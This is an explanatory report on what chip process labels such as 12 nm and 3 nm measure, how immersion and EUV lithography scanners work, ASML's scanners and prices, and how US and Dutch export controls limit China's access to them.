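# The 12 nm and 3 nm lithography gap and China's access to advanced chip manufacturing

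## What 12 nm, 3 nm and other chip sizes measure

Lithography is the chipmaking step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Chinese companies can buy older lithography machines but have never had access to the best ones, and people often describe the gap as "12 nm against 3 nm". These figures are commercial names for two generations of chipmaking. Although "nm" stands for nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, neither figure measures a machine's precision or the size of any part of a chip.

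Chipmakers in China and Taiwan have moved past 12 nm and 3 nm, respectively. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), ships 7 nm-class chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC started volume production of its 2 nm generation in the last quarter of 2025.

A factory prints a chip in layers, one on top of another. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. A lithography machine, called a scanner, then projects the pattern of a mask onto the film. A chemical bath washes away the film where the light struck it (or, with some photoresists, where it did not), and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Then the factory strips the remaining film, lays down fresh material and starts on the next layer. The lowest layers form the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and more than a dozen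 layers of metal wiring above connect them.

Three separate quantities in this work come in nanometres:

- The process label, which engineers call a node, is the name of the whole recipe: "12 nm", "3 nm".
- Resolution belongs to the scanner. It is half the smallest pitch the scanner can print in one exposure, where pitch means the distance from one line to the next identical line in a repeating pattern.
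- Overlay also belongs to the scanner, and is the distance by which a printed layer may be out of line with the layer beneath it.

A single factory can have a label of 7, a resolution of 38 and an overlay below 2, all in nanometres and all correct.

### How the labels came loose from the chip

Chip size labels once stood for a length. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* traces them to two dimensions that were nearly equal for a long time. Gate length is the distance between the two ends of a transistor, spanned by a control electrode called the gate. A shorter gate generally made the transistor switch faster. Metal half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Chipmakers typically shrank both dimensions by about 30% with each generation, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and let about twice as many fit on the same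 silicon. *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, by Intel's Mark Bohr, lists the resulting names as 90 nm, 65 nm, 45 nm and 32 nm.

Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than other features to make chips faster. Transistors of the 130 nm generation had 70 nm gates. The industry site SemiWiki compared gate lengths with labels for Intel and TSMC and found that they matched down to 500 nm. From there to 32 nm the gate was shorter than the label, and it became longer than the label once chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin. Moore notes that when Intel made that change at its 22 nm generation in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide. By the 7 nm generation, gates were 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent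 a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*.

Chip size labels kept shrinking by the same ratio after they stopped corresponding to a physical dimension. EDACafe (2020) quotes a complaint in the international engineering roadmap for the chip industry that each label became "70% of whatever the name of the node of the previous generation was". Multiplying 14 by 0.7 repeatedly gives numbers close to 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2.

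No authority enforces even that rule. Bohr complained that some companies had moved to new names with little or no gain in density. He had a competitive interest in saying so, because Intel's 14 nm process packed transistors more tightly than the processes its rivals sold as 14 or 16 nm, but the complaint was fair. TSMC's 16 nm process, for instance, has the same wiring layers as its 20 nm process, according to WikiChip's *16 nm lithography process*, but uses FinFET transistors. Intel later adjusted its own names, and in 2021 it renamed its "10 nm Enhanced SuperFin" process "Intel 7".

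Manufacturers can therefore use the same number for quite different products. Published figures for the first "3 nm" processes are about 143 million transistors per square millimetre at Intel, 150 million at Samsung and 197 million at TSMC.

### TSMC's 12 nm process is a version of its 16 nm process

The "12 nm" in the popular comparison is a loose label even by these standards. In its annual report for 2017, TSMC describes its 12 nm process, 12FFC, as the latest member of its 16 nm family and says volume production began in the second half of that year. On the day 12FFC was launched, McLellan (2017) wrote in *TSMC Announces New 12FFC Process* that it derived from the third version of the 16 nm process. Cadence, the design-software company where he worked, calls it an optical shrink, meaning the factory prints an existing layout at a slightly smaller scale. 12FFC also came with a new library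 of cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. McLellan reported that a design using this library takes up 9–12% less area.

McLellan's area figures imply that TSMC's step from 16 nm to 12 nm raised density by 10–14%, and the published densities of the two processes differ by 17%. If the names were lengths, the gain would have been 78%, since (16/12)² is 1.78. Sources disagree on whether the wiring became finer. WikiChip reports a somewhat tighter metal pitch for 12 nm, while SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives a minimum pitch of 64 nm for both. TSMC's *Power, Performance, Area (PPA) and Value Optimized* shows that the company still sells the two as one family, and its list of generations goes from 16 nm to 7 nm with no entry for 12 nm.

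### The dimensions behind the labels

Gate pitch, metal pitch and transistor density are better measures than labels such as 12 nm and 3 nm. Gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and metal pitch is the smallest distance from one wire to the next. Multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, so it also reflects how well the designers have laid out the cells.

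A count needs a convention, because different circuits pack differently. Bohr's formula uses two common cells. One is a NAND gate, a very simple circuit of four transistors, and the other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. Bohr left out on-chip memory (SRAM) and wanted companies to report it separately because it packs far more tightly than logic. In TSMC's 5 nm process, according to Moore, a block of pure memory holds the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the figure for logic.

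The table gives the values for TSMC, which has produced every one of these generations.

| Process label | Volume production | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 2015 | 90 | 64 | 29 |
| 12 nm | 2017 | 90 | 64 | 34 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 57 | 40 | 91–97 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 51 | 28 | about 135 |
| 3 nm (second version, N3E) | 2023 | 48 | 23 | 216 |
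| 2 nm | 2025 | 48 | 26 | about 260 to 313 |

In the 5 nm row, the gate pitch is the industry roadmap's figure for that generation, and the density comes from TSMC's statement that N3E has 1.6 times the logic density of its 5 nm process (216 ÷ 1.6 = 135). The 2 nm row is the least certain. A published density of 313 would put the process 45% above N3E, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports that TSMC promises up to 20% more for pure logic and 15% for mixed designs. A 20% increase over 216 gives about 260. The 313 figure probably comes from a different counting method, so 260 is safer to compare with the other rows.

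None of the dimensions in the table is close to the size in its label. From 16 nm to 2 nm, the label shrinks to an eighth, but the gate pitch shrinks by less than half. The pitches barely change in the last step, so the gain in density there must come from the design of the transistors and cells.

If 12 and 3 were lengths, as the popular comparison assumes, a 3 nm process would fit (12/3)² = 16 times as many transistors into the same area. The published densities in the table, 216 and 34, give a ratio of 6.4. Multiplying the two pitches for each process gives a slightly lower ratio of 5.2 (90 × 64 divided by 48 × 23). Reading the labels as lengths therefore overstates the difference by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

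Nearly all of the exaggeration arises below 7 nm. Between 12 nm and 7 nm, the labels imply a 2.9-fold increase in density, and density rises 2.7 to 2.9 times. TSMC's 2018 annual report fits this, as it states that the 7 nm process has more than three times the logic density of 16 nm. Between 7 nm and 3 nm, the labels imply a 5.4-fold increase, but density rises only 2.2 to 2.4 times. This is the range that matters for China, whose best factories work in the 7 nm class. SMIC's processes are not copies of TSMC's, though, and their measured dimensions differ somewhat from the 7 nm row.

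Even a ratio of slightly more than two overstates the density gain for some chips. N3E's memory cells are no smaller than those of the 5 nm process, so TSMC gives a 1.6-fold density gain over 5 nm for logic but only 1.3-fold for a whole chip. Finished chips are also less dense than the nominal figure for their process. Nvidia's Turing graphics chips of 2018, which TSMC made on a 12 nm process, held about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the nominal 34 million.

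Density doesn't measure power consumption, which matters a lot in a data centre. TSMC advertised 30% lower power at the same speed for 5 nm over 7 nm, and a further 25–30% for 3 nm over 5 nm. Together, these reductions imply that a 3 nm chip would need about half the power of a 7 nm chip for the same work. These are the seller's figures for favourable cases, but they suggest that the gap in energy use is about as wide as the gap in density.

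### What a scanner's own figures mean

The pitches in the table describe finished chips, and a scanner does not have to print them in one go. SemiAnalysis gives the usual formula for the smallest feature a scanner can print, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

CD is the critical dimension, here the half-pitch, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The coefficient k₁ accounts for everything else about the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25 for a single exposure.

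An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has water between the lens and the wafer. Its numerical aperture (NA) is 1.35, so its resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which corresponds to a pitch of 72 nm. The wires of a 16 nm or 12 nm chip have a pitch of 64 nm, which is too small for a single exposure.

Factories get past the limit with multiple patterning, which builds one dense layer through several exposures or added processing steps. SemiAnalysis considers quadruple patterning, which produces lines at a quarter of the pitch the scanner printed, the most that makes economic sense. With this method, the scanner can print a 160 nm pitch to produce the 40 nm pitch of a 7 nm chip. The printed half-pitch is 80 nm and k₁ is 0.56, comfortably above the limit. TSMC and SMIC both reached 7 nm this way, without the EUV scanners (extreme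 ultraviolet, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm) that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The same calculation for the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process gives a k₁ of 0.39, which is harder but still above the limit. SemiAnalysis concludes that immersion scanners could make such chips too, at a higher cost than EUV.

A scanner therefore has no process label of its own. The label depends on how many extra steps a factory will pay for and on how accurately each pattern lands on the one before, which is called overlay. On a 40 nm pitch, a wire and the gap beside it are each about 20 nm wide. A connection that lands 8 nm off is misplaced by two-fifths of that width, and it may make poor contact with its own wire or touch the neighbouring one. The 7 nm generation needs an overlay of 3.6 nm, according to the industry roadmap. ASML's most advanced immersion scanner achieves 1.5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis.

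### The "8 nm" scanner of 2024

In September 2024, a catalogue of new Chinese-made equipment from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set off a wave of excitement based on a confusion of these quantities. The catalogue covered equipment from machine tools to ships and included two scanners for making chips. The ministry lists the more advanced scanner, which uses 193 nm light, with a resolution of 65 nm or better and an overlay of 8 nm or better. The other uses 248 nm light and has a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 25 nm.

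Some readers mistook the 8 nm overlay figure for the size of the chips. The market research firm TrendForce wrote that the machine could make chips "of 8 nanometers and below", and also misprinted its wavelength as 248 nm. *国产光刻机“套刻≤8nm”意味着什么* (2024), an article in the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报, reported that people in China spoke of an "8 nm scanner". It explained that the figure describes the alignment between layers and does not show that the machine can make 8 nm chips. A later TrendForce analysis has the right figures.

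In the catalogue, the ministry used a process label, usually 28 nm or better, as the requirement for etching machines, furnaces and most other wafer-processing equipment. For the two scanners, it set no process label and specified only wavelength, resolution and overlay.

The obstacle to making 7 nm chips with such a machine is its overlay. Its resolution of 65 nm means a pitch of 130 nm in one exposure, and fourfold patterning would reduce that to about 33 nm, below the 40 nm pitch of a 7 nm chip. SemiAnalysis had calculated that scanners of this type, which work without water, could reach a 40 nm pitch by the same method, with a k₁ of 0.385. But the 8 nm figure that caused the excitement is the machine's overlay, which is more than twice what the roadmap allows for that generation and is therefore the best evidence against an 8 nm chip.

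海峡都市报 cites a rule of thumb that a production process's label can be about three times the scanner's overlay. That would give 24 nm, and the paper puts the theoretical limit at 28 nm. Industry sources it consulted thought even 28 nm was too generous. Overall, the paper judges that the machine is an improved version of an earlier Chinese scanner with 90 nm resolution and suits chips of the 55–65 nm generations.

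Zafar, in *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking*, compares the Chinese scanner with the nearest machine in ASML's range, the XT:1460K. The two have the same resolution, but he gives ASML's overlay as under 2.5 nm, while 海峡都市报 gives 5 nm for the same model. Both figures are well below the Chinese scanner's 8 nm. ASML had been selling scanners with at least this resolution since 2009, hence the fifteen years in his title. Fifteen years is a fair measure of the gap in resolution, but little can be learned from a specification sheet about how many wafers a machine processes per hour or how often it breaks down.

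The scanner's place in the catalogue also doesn't mean that a factory was using it. The ministry reserves the list for equipment that has made a technical breakthrough but is not yet established on the market. TrendForce explains that the list is meant to help such equipment find its first customers through subsidies.

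## The scanner China can buy and the scanner it cannot

China's makers of advanced chips print with scanners from ASML. They have been able to buy immersion DUV scanners, including the NXT:1970i and its successor, the NXT:1980i. In October 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* listed one version, the NXT:1980Di, among the machines ASML could still sell to China, though such sales need a Dutch export licence. ASML has never sold an EUV scanner there. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, US pressure has blocked those sales since 2019, even though Chinese customers had already placed orders.

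The table compares the NXT:1980Di with one of ASML's best immersion scanners, its standard EUV scanner, and its newest type, a "High-NA" EUV scanner whose mirrors gather a wider cone of light.

| Scanner | Type | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Resolution (nm) | Overlay between machines (nm) | Wafers per hour | Price (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 38 | 2.5 | 275 | under 120 (average for immersion) |
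| NXT:2100i | Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 38 | 1.3 | 295 | under 120 (average for immersion) |
| NXE:3800E | Standard EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 13 | 0.9 | 220 | 180 to 280 |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.7 | 175 | 380 to 400 |

ASML's better immersion scanner has the same resolution as the one it sells to China, but it places each layer more accurately on the layer below.

ASML measures overlay in two ways. Single-machine overlay applies when the same scanner, using the same one of its two wafer tables, prints every layer on a wafer. Matched-machine overlay applies when different scanners print the layers, which gives a busy factory more freedom to schedule its work. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists single-machine overlay of 1.6 nm and matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists 0.9 and 1.3 nm. Its matched-machine figure is 13% better than the previous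 model's, which implies 1.5 nm for that model, the same value SemiAnalysis gave for ASML's best immersion scanner.

Even the older scanner, the NXT:1980Di, has a specified overlay of 2.5 nm, which is within the 3.6 nm that the industry roadmap allows for the 7 nm generation. The Chinese scanner's 8 nm overlay exceeds that limit. The NXT:1980Di's margin is smaller in practice, because scanner makers measure overlay on test wafers and real products come out worse.

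The older machine is also fast. ASML (2015) announced the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers per hour, a 10% improvement, which implies about 250 for the earlier 1970 series. The later NXT:1980Fi reaches 330 with the same resolution and matched-machine overlay, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. The NXT:2150i, at the top of the immersion range, processes about 310 wafers per hour, 5% more than the NXT:2100i, and has 15% better overlay on actual products, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i*.

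An immersion scanner can expose 275 wafers per hour, compared with 220 for the NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner. But these rates assume one exposure per wafer. A dense layer that needs three exposures on an immersion scanner would cut its output to about 92 wafers per hour, while the NXE:3800E could print many such layers in one exposure, still at 220 wafers per hour.

### What the machines cost

The prices in the table are less certain than the technical figures. Tom's Hardware gives roughly $180 million for the NXE:3800E and $380 million for the EXE:5200B. 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026) puts High-NA machines at up to $400 million.

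ASML's sales suggest that a standard EUV scanner costs considerably more than $180 million. ASML's *Financial performance* reports that the company sold four High-NA and 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025. Together they brought in €11.6 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* converts to $13.8 billion. If the four High-NA machines cost $380 million each, the other 44 averaged about $280 million. The Korean memory maker SK hynix recently ordered about 30 EUV systems for $7.9 billion, or roughly $263 million each, which supports a figure in that range.

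For immersion scanners, the same accounts give only an upper limit on the average price. ASML's system sales other than EUV came to about €12.9 billion in 2025. That total covers 131 immersion scanners, 148 simpler DUV machines and ASML's measuring equipment. Dividing all of it by the 131 immersion scanners gives €98 million each, or about $117 million, so their real average price must be lower.

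### What sets the resolution

The Rayleigh criterion, introduced earlier, explains why the two immersion scanners share one resolution and why EUV improves on it so much:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Light passing through a fine pattern spreads out, or diffracts, and the finer the pattern, the wider it spreads. To image a pattern of lines, the lens must collect at least two of the diffracted beams and bring them together on the wafer, where they interfere to form bright and dark stripes. Light with a shorter wavelength spreads less, so the same lens can image finer patterns with it. The lens's numerical aperture is n × sin θ, where θ is the steepest angle from the vertical at which the lens can bring beams to the wafer, and n is the refractive index of the material above the wafer (1 for air or a vacuum).

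The limit of 0.25 for k₁ follows from the same picture. Two beams arriving from opposite sides at the steepest possible angle make stripes with a pitch of wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture), and half of that pitch is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. No adjustment of the light or the mask can produce finer stripes in one exposure. In practice k₁ stays above 0.25, because a factory needs enough contrast to print the pattern reliably across a whole wafer.

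Working backwards from the resolution of each scanner gives its k₁:

- Immersion DUV: 0.266 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 38 nm
- Standard EUV: 0.318 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 13 nm
- High-NA EUV: 0.326 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 = 8 nm

Immersion scanners are close to their physical limit of 36 nm, so ASML's newer immersion models improve overlay and speed instead of resolution. The EUV scanners can still improve somewhat in resolution, with limits of about 10 and 6 nm.

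EUV light has one-fourteenth the wavelength of DUV light, but EUV scanners' resolution is only about three times finer. Most of this shortfall comes from the numerical aperture, which drops from 1.35 to 0.33 because EUV scanners must use mirrors instead of lenses and cannot have water above the wafer. High-NA scanners recover part of that loss.

The smallest pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is twice its resolution: 76 nm for immersion DUV, 26 nm for standard EUV and 16 nm for High-NA EUV. An immersion scanner therefore needs multiple patterning even for the 64 nm-pitch wiring in TSMC's 12 nm process.

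A standard EUV scanner can print the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process and the 28 nm pitch of its 5 nm process in one exposure each. The 23 nm pitch of the 3 nm process is finer than the 26 nm the scanner is rated for, though still above the physical limit of about 20 nm. A factory can print it with one very demanding exposure or with multiple exposures, so EUV reduces the need for multiple patterning but doesn't always remove it.

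### How an immersion scanner works

In an immersion DUV scanner, an argon fluoride laser fires about 6,000 pulses per second. Lenses spread the light into an even strip, which passes through the mask. A second, much larger set of lenses shrinks the image fourfold and projects it onto the wafer. The strip is narrower than the pattern, so the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions under the light until the scanner has printed the whole field, an area of up to 26 × 33 mm. Then the wafer moves to the next field.

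The water between the last lens and the wafer has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so the numerical aperture can exceed the limit of 1 that applies in air. At ASML's value of 1.35, the most slanted light reaches the wafer at about 70° from the vertical, since 1.44 × sin 70° ≈ 1.35. Even a perfect lens could not exceed 1.44 with water, so better optics can add little.

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has room for about 80 full-size fields. At 275 wafers per hour, the scanner spends 13 seconds on each wafer, or about a sixth of a second per field. While it exposes one wafer, it measures the next on its second table and calculates how to correct for small distortions. At this speed, it must still align each layer to within 2.5 nm of the one below.

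### How an EUV scanner makes and steers its light

No laser suitable for a chip factory produces 13.5 nm light at the required power. ASML's scanners get it from tin, by the following steps:

1. A generator melts tin and shoots it into a vacuum chamber as a stream of about 50,000 droplets per second. Each droplet is narrower than a human hair.
2. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet and flattens it into a disc. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser then turns the disc into plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light.
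3. A curved mirror beside the plasma collects the light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. A thin flow of hydrogen keeps tin from building up on the mirror.
4. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask is itself a mirror, with light-absorbing material on the parts that should stay dark.
5. A final set of mirrors shrinks the image and projects it onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move under the light as they do in an immersion scanner.

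EUV scanners need mirrors and a vacuum because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including glass lenses and air. Polished metal reflects very little of it when the light strikes head-on, so each mirror is coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with each pair about 7 nm thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing makes these reflections add up to about 70% of the incoming light.

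Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so only about 3% remains after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). The mirrors absorb most of the rest as heat, which bends them slightly and distorts the image. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* lists control of mirror heating, a stronger light source and faster wafer tables among that model's improvements.

Each EUV photon also carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same amount of energy delivers a fourteenth as many photons. If too few arrive, random variation in where they land leaves some features badly printed. A factory can reduce these errors by using a higher dose, meaning more light energy per square centimetre, but then each wafer takes longer to expose. ASML rates the NXE:3800E at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

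A more powerful light source is therefore very useful. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source, which its *Strategic report* describes as the result of 25 years of engineering. But stronger light creates problems elsewhere in the machine, including at the pellicle, a very thin membrane that protects the mask from dust. EUV light has to cross the pellicle twice, on the way to the mask and on the way back. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's present pellicles let through more than 90% of the light at a source power of 380 watts. For sources of 600 to 1,000 watts, the industry is turning to pellicles made of carbon nanotubes, which can withstand temperatures above 1,500 °C.

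### Why it is hard to copy

Knowing how EUV light works isn't enough to build a scanner a factory can use. The laser has to hit tens of thousands of moving droplets every second, for months at a time. The mirrors need a surface accurate to a small fraction of a nanometre. The tables holding the mask and wafer have to move quickly in a vacuum without losing their position. A weakness in any of these parts lowers the machine's output or ruins its alignment.

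About 5,100 suppliers produce most of the parts and modules in ASML's systems, and ASML develops its projection optics with the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. A competitor would need to replace the specialised suppliers as well as ASML's own design work.

The machines also improved slowly after they first worked. ASML introduced its standard EUV line in 2013, but dates its first shipment for high-volume manufacturing to 2018. Since then, it has cut the energy used per wafer pass by 57%. The NXE:3600D processes 160 wafers per hour and the newer NXE:3800E processes 220, though ASML's chief executive cites 230. Van Gerven reports in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that the newer model also tightened matched-machine overlay from 1.1 to 0.9 nm. A first working EUV machine would therefore be far from the one ASML sells today. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and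 development across all its products in 2025.

### What High-NA adds

High-NA scanners use the same 13.5 nm light as standard EUV scanners, but their larger mirrors gather more of it. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* advertises features 1.7 times smaller in one exposure, and 2.9 times the transistor density. The second figure is the square of the first and describes what one exposure can print. A finished chip may gain less, because chipmakers can already print finer patterns on standard EUV scanners by using two exposures.

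The wider cone of light comes with a smaller field, the area a scanner prints at once. A High-NA scanner's field is 26 × 16.5 mm, half that of other scanners. The largest single pieces of silicon in Nvidia's AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, measure about 800 mm², too large for the 429 mm² High-NA field. To print one with a High-NA scanner, a factory has to join two exposures with great precision, which engineers call stitching.

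Stitching probably explains why sources give two speeds for the EXE:5200B. ASML's annual report rates it at 175 wafers per hour, while Tom's Hardware lists 175 without stitching and 135 with it. 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (September 2026) also gave 135 wafers per hour as the speed the machine had reached for volume production, with more than 180 planned.

The High-NA scanner's speeds assume a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, compared with 30 for the NXE:3800E. It processes fewer wafers per hour because each one receives a higher dose, but at 175 wafers per hour it delivers about a third more light energy in that time (175 × 50 against 220 × 30).

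ASML and three of its customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, want to solve the field problem by using 12-inch masks instead of 6-inch ones. ASML's chief technology officer said this could raise High-NA throughput by 40%, according to a report cited by 金融界. TSMC and ASML aim to have a test line for making the masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033.

Adoption is still early. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counts 10 High-NA systems in operation at four customers, with three more on the way. The machines were available for use 84% of the time as of September, according to 凤凰网, and ASML expects 90% by the end of 2026. The NXT:1980Di is available more than 97% of the time. Intel plans to use High-NA for its coming 14A process. TechSpot's *ASML's most advanced EUV machine is now central to Intel's comeback strategy* reports that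 Intel has completed acceptance tests on its first EXE:5200B, which has an overlay of 0.7 nm. Samsung plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2028 and TSMC in 2030.

TSMC reached its 3 nm and 2 nm generations without using High-NA scanners in volume production. The standard EUV scanner is the important machine that China's factories lack for the chips they are now trying to match.

### ASML's place in the market

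ASML has a monopoly on EUV scanners, and Tom's Hardware estimates that it holds about 83% of the whole lithography market. Its main foreign competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan, so Chinese factories have at least one other possible supplier of those scanners.

Canon, another Japanese company, avoids the optical limit with a nanoimprint machine that presses a patterned template into a soft film on the wafer. It costs about $15–20 million and can print lines 14 nm wide, nearly as fine as a standard EUV scanner's 13 nm. But it handles only 80 to 100 wafers per hour, and its overlay of 2.4 to 3.2 nm is closer to the NXT:1980Di's than to an EUV scanner's. Because the template touches the film, a single trapped particle can ruin a chip. Tom's Hardware judges the method more suitable for memory, whose patterns repeat, and says no major foundry has committed to it for large-scale production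 of logic chips.

Advanced chip factories still need immersion scanners alongside EUV. They use EUV for the finest layers of a chip and print most of the others with DUV machines. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025, nearly three times the number of EUV scanners it sold. The scanners China can buy are therefore similar to machines that TSMC still needs for its most advanced chips.

ASML cannot meet current demand. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the latest quarter. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to expand capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, but customers keep raising their forecasts. Even if governments lifted the EUV ban, Chinese chipmakers would probably have to wait behind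 customers who have already ordered.

Chinese chipmakers stocked up on immersion scanners before Dutch restrictions tightened. Tom's Hardware estimates that they bought 70% of those ASML sold in 2024. By the first quarter of 2026, China accounted for 19% of ASML's system sales. The machines already in Chinese factories could remain useful for a long time if they receive maintenance and spare parts. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use.

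## How export rules draw the line: overlay, process label and buyer

Whether ASML may sell a scanner to a Chinese company depends on how accurate the machine is, which chips the buyer's factory makes and sometimes on the buyer's name. The United States and the Netherlands built up these tests in stages:

| In force from | Government | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No licences for EUV scanners to China |
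| October 2022 | United States | Licence for US goods going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at the 16/14 nm label or below |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licence for immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| November 2023 | United States | Authority over certain foreign scanners with any US content |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licence for immersion scanners with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
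| December 2024 | United States | Authority over more foreign-made tools, with 33 countries exempt |
| January 2025 | United States | Foundries must presume that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips |

The EUV refusal is the simplest of these measures. According to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a Washington think tank commentary, the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to deny China the machines. EUV scanners already needed an export licence, so the refusal required no new rule. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick has since told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV system could be operating in China. ASML denied the claim.

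### The military purpose

The US government gives a military reason for its controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the October 2022 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists uses of advanced chips and supercomputers that it attributes to China. They include designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, planning military operations, electronic warfare and radar. The rule also cites surveillance and human rights abuses.

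Most advanced chips go into civilian products. The Bureau justifies restricting the factories that make them by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. It argues that a seller often can't tell whether a chip will serve a civilian or a military use, so it requires a licence for American help with the most advanced chips even when the end use is unknown.

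Companies and other commenters objected that the rule was too broad and that US allies had not adopted the same controls. Some warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its follow-up rule of October 2023, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that it had used a "scalpel approach" and that the matter was too urgent to wait for international agreement.

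The Dutch government also cites advanced weapons but doesn't name China as the target. In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), it called its first order "country-neutral".

Supporters of tighter controls often have more than military aims. CNAS wants to preserve the American lead in AI and to protect US chipmakers from cheaper Chinese competition. The second, commercial aim would justify restricting far more equipment than a strictly military aim would.

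### The line by machine

The Dutch rules classify scanners by their technical performance. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a ministerial order in the Dutch government gazette, requires a licence for a 193 nm scanner that meets two conditions:

- It can print features of 45 nm or less, according to the Rayleigh formula with k₁ set at 0.25.
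- Its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less. This is the single-machine overlay described earlier.

The resolution condition separates immersion scanners from "dry" ones, which work without water. ASML's immersion scanners have a calculated resolution of 36 nm. A dry scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.93 has a calculated resolution of 52 nm, so it needs no licence under this paragraph. To reach 45 nm, a scanner needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07, which is impossible in air.

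The overlay condition separates ASML's newer immersion scanners from its older ones. The NXT:2100i, with an overlay of 0.9 nm, is well within the 1.5 nm limit. The NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, was just outside it, so China could continue to buy it without a Dutch licence.

The Dutch government extended the requirement to older machines a year later. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) adds immersion scanners with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. TrendForce reported that this covers ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. If the rule had used matched-machine overlay, the NXT:1980Di, at 2.5 nm, would have fallen just outside the new band.

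A licence requirement can block sales or just add paperwork, depending on how the government decides applications. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) promises case-by-case decisions and states that the measure "is not an export ban". For the more accurate scanners, the effect has been close to a ban. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment in 2025, found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2100i and NXT:2050i fell to zero in 2024. Orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled that year.

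ASML called the 2024 extension a "technical change" that would not affect its financial outlook, according to The Jordan Times. The ministry expected only nine licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. China was buying dozens of these scanners, so a single licence presumably covers many machines.

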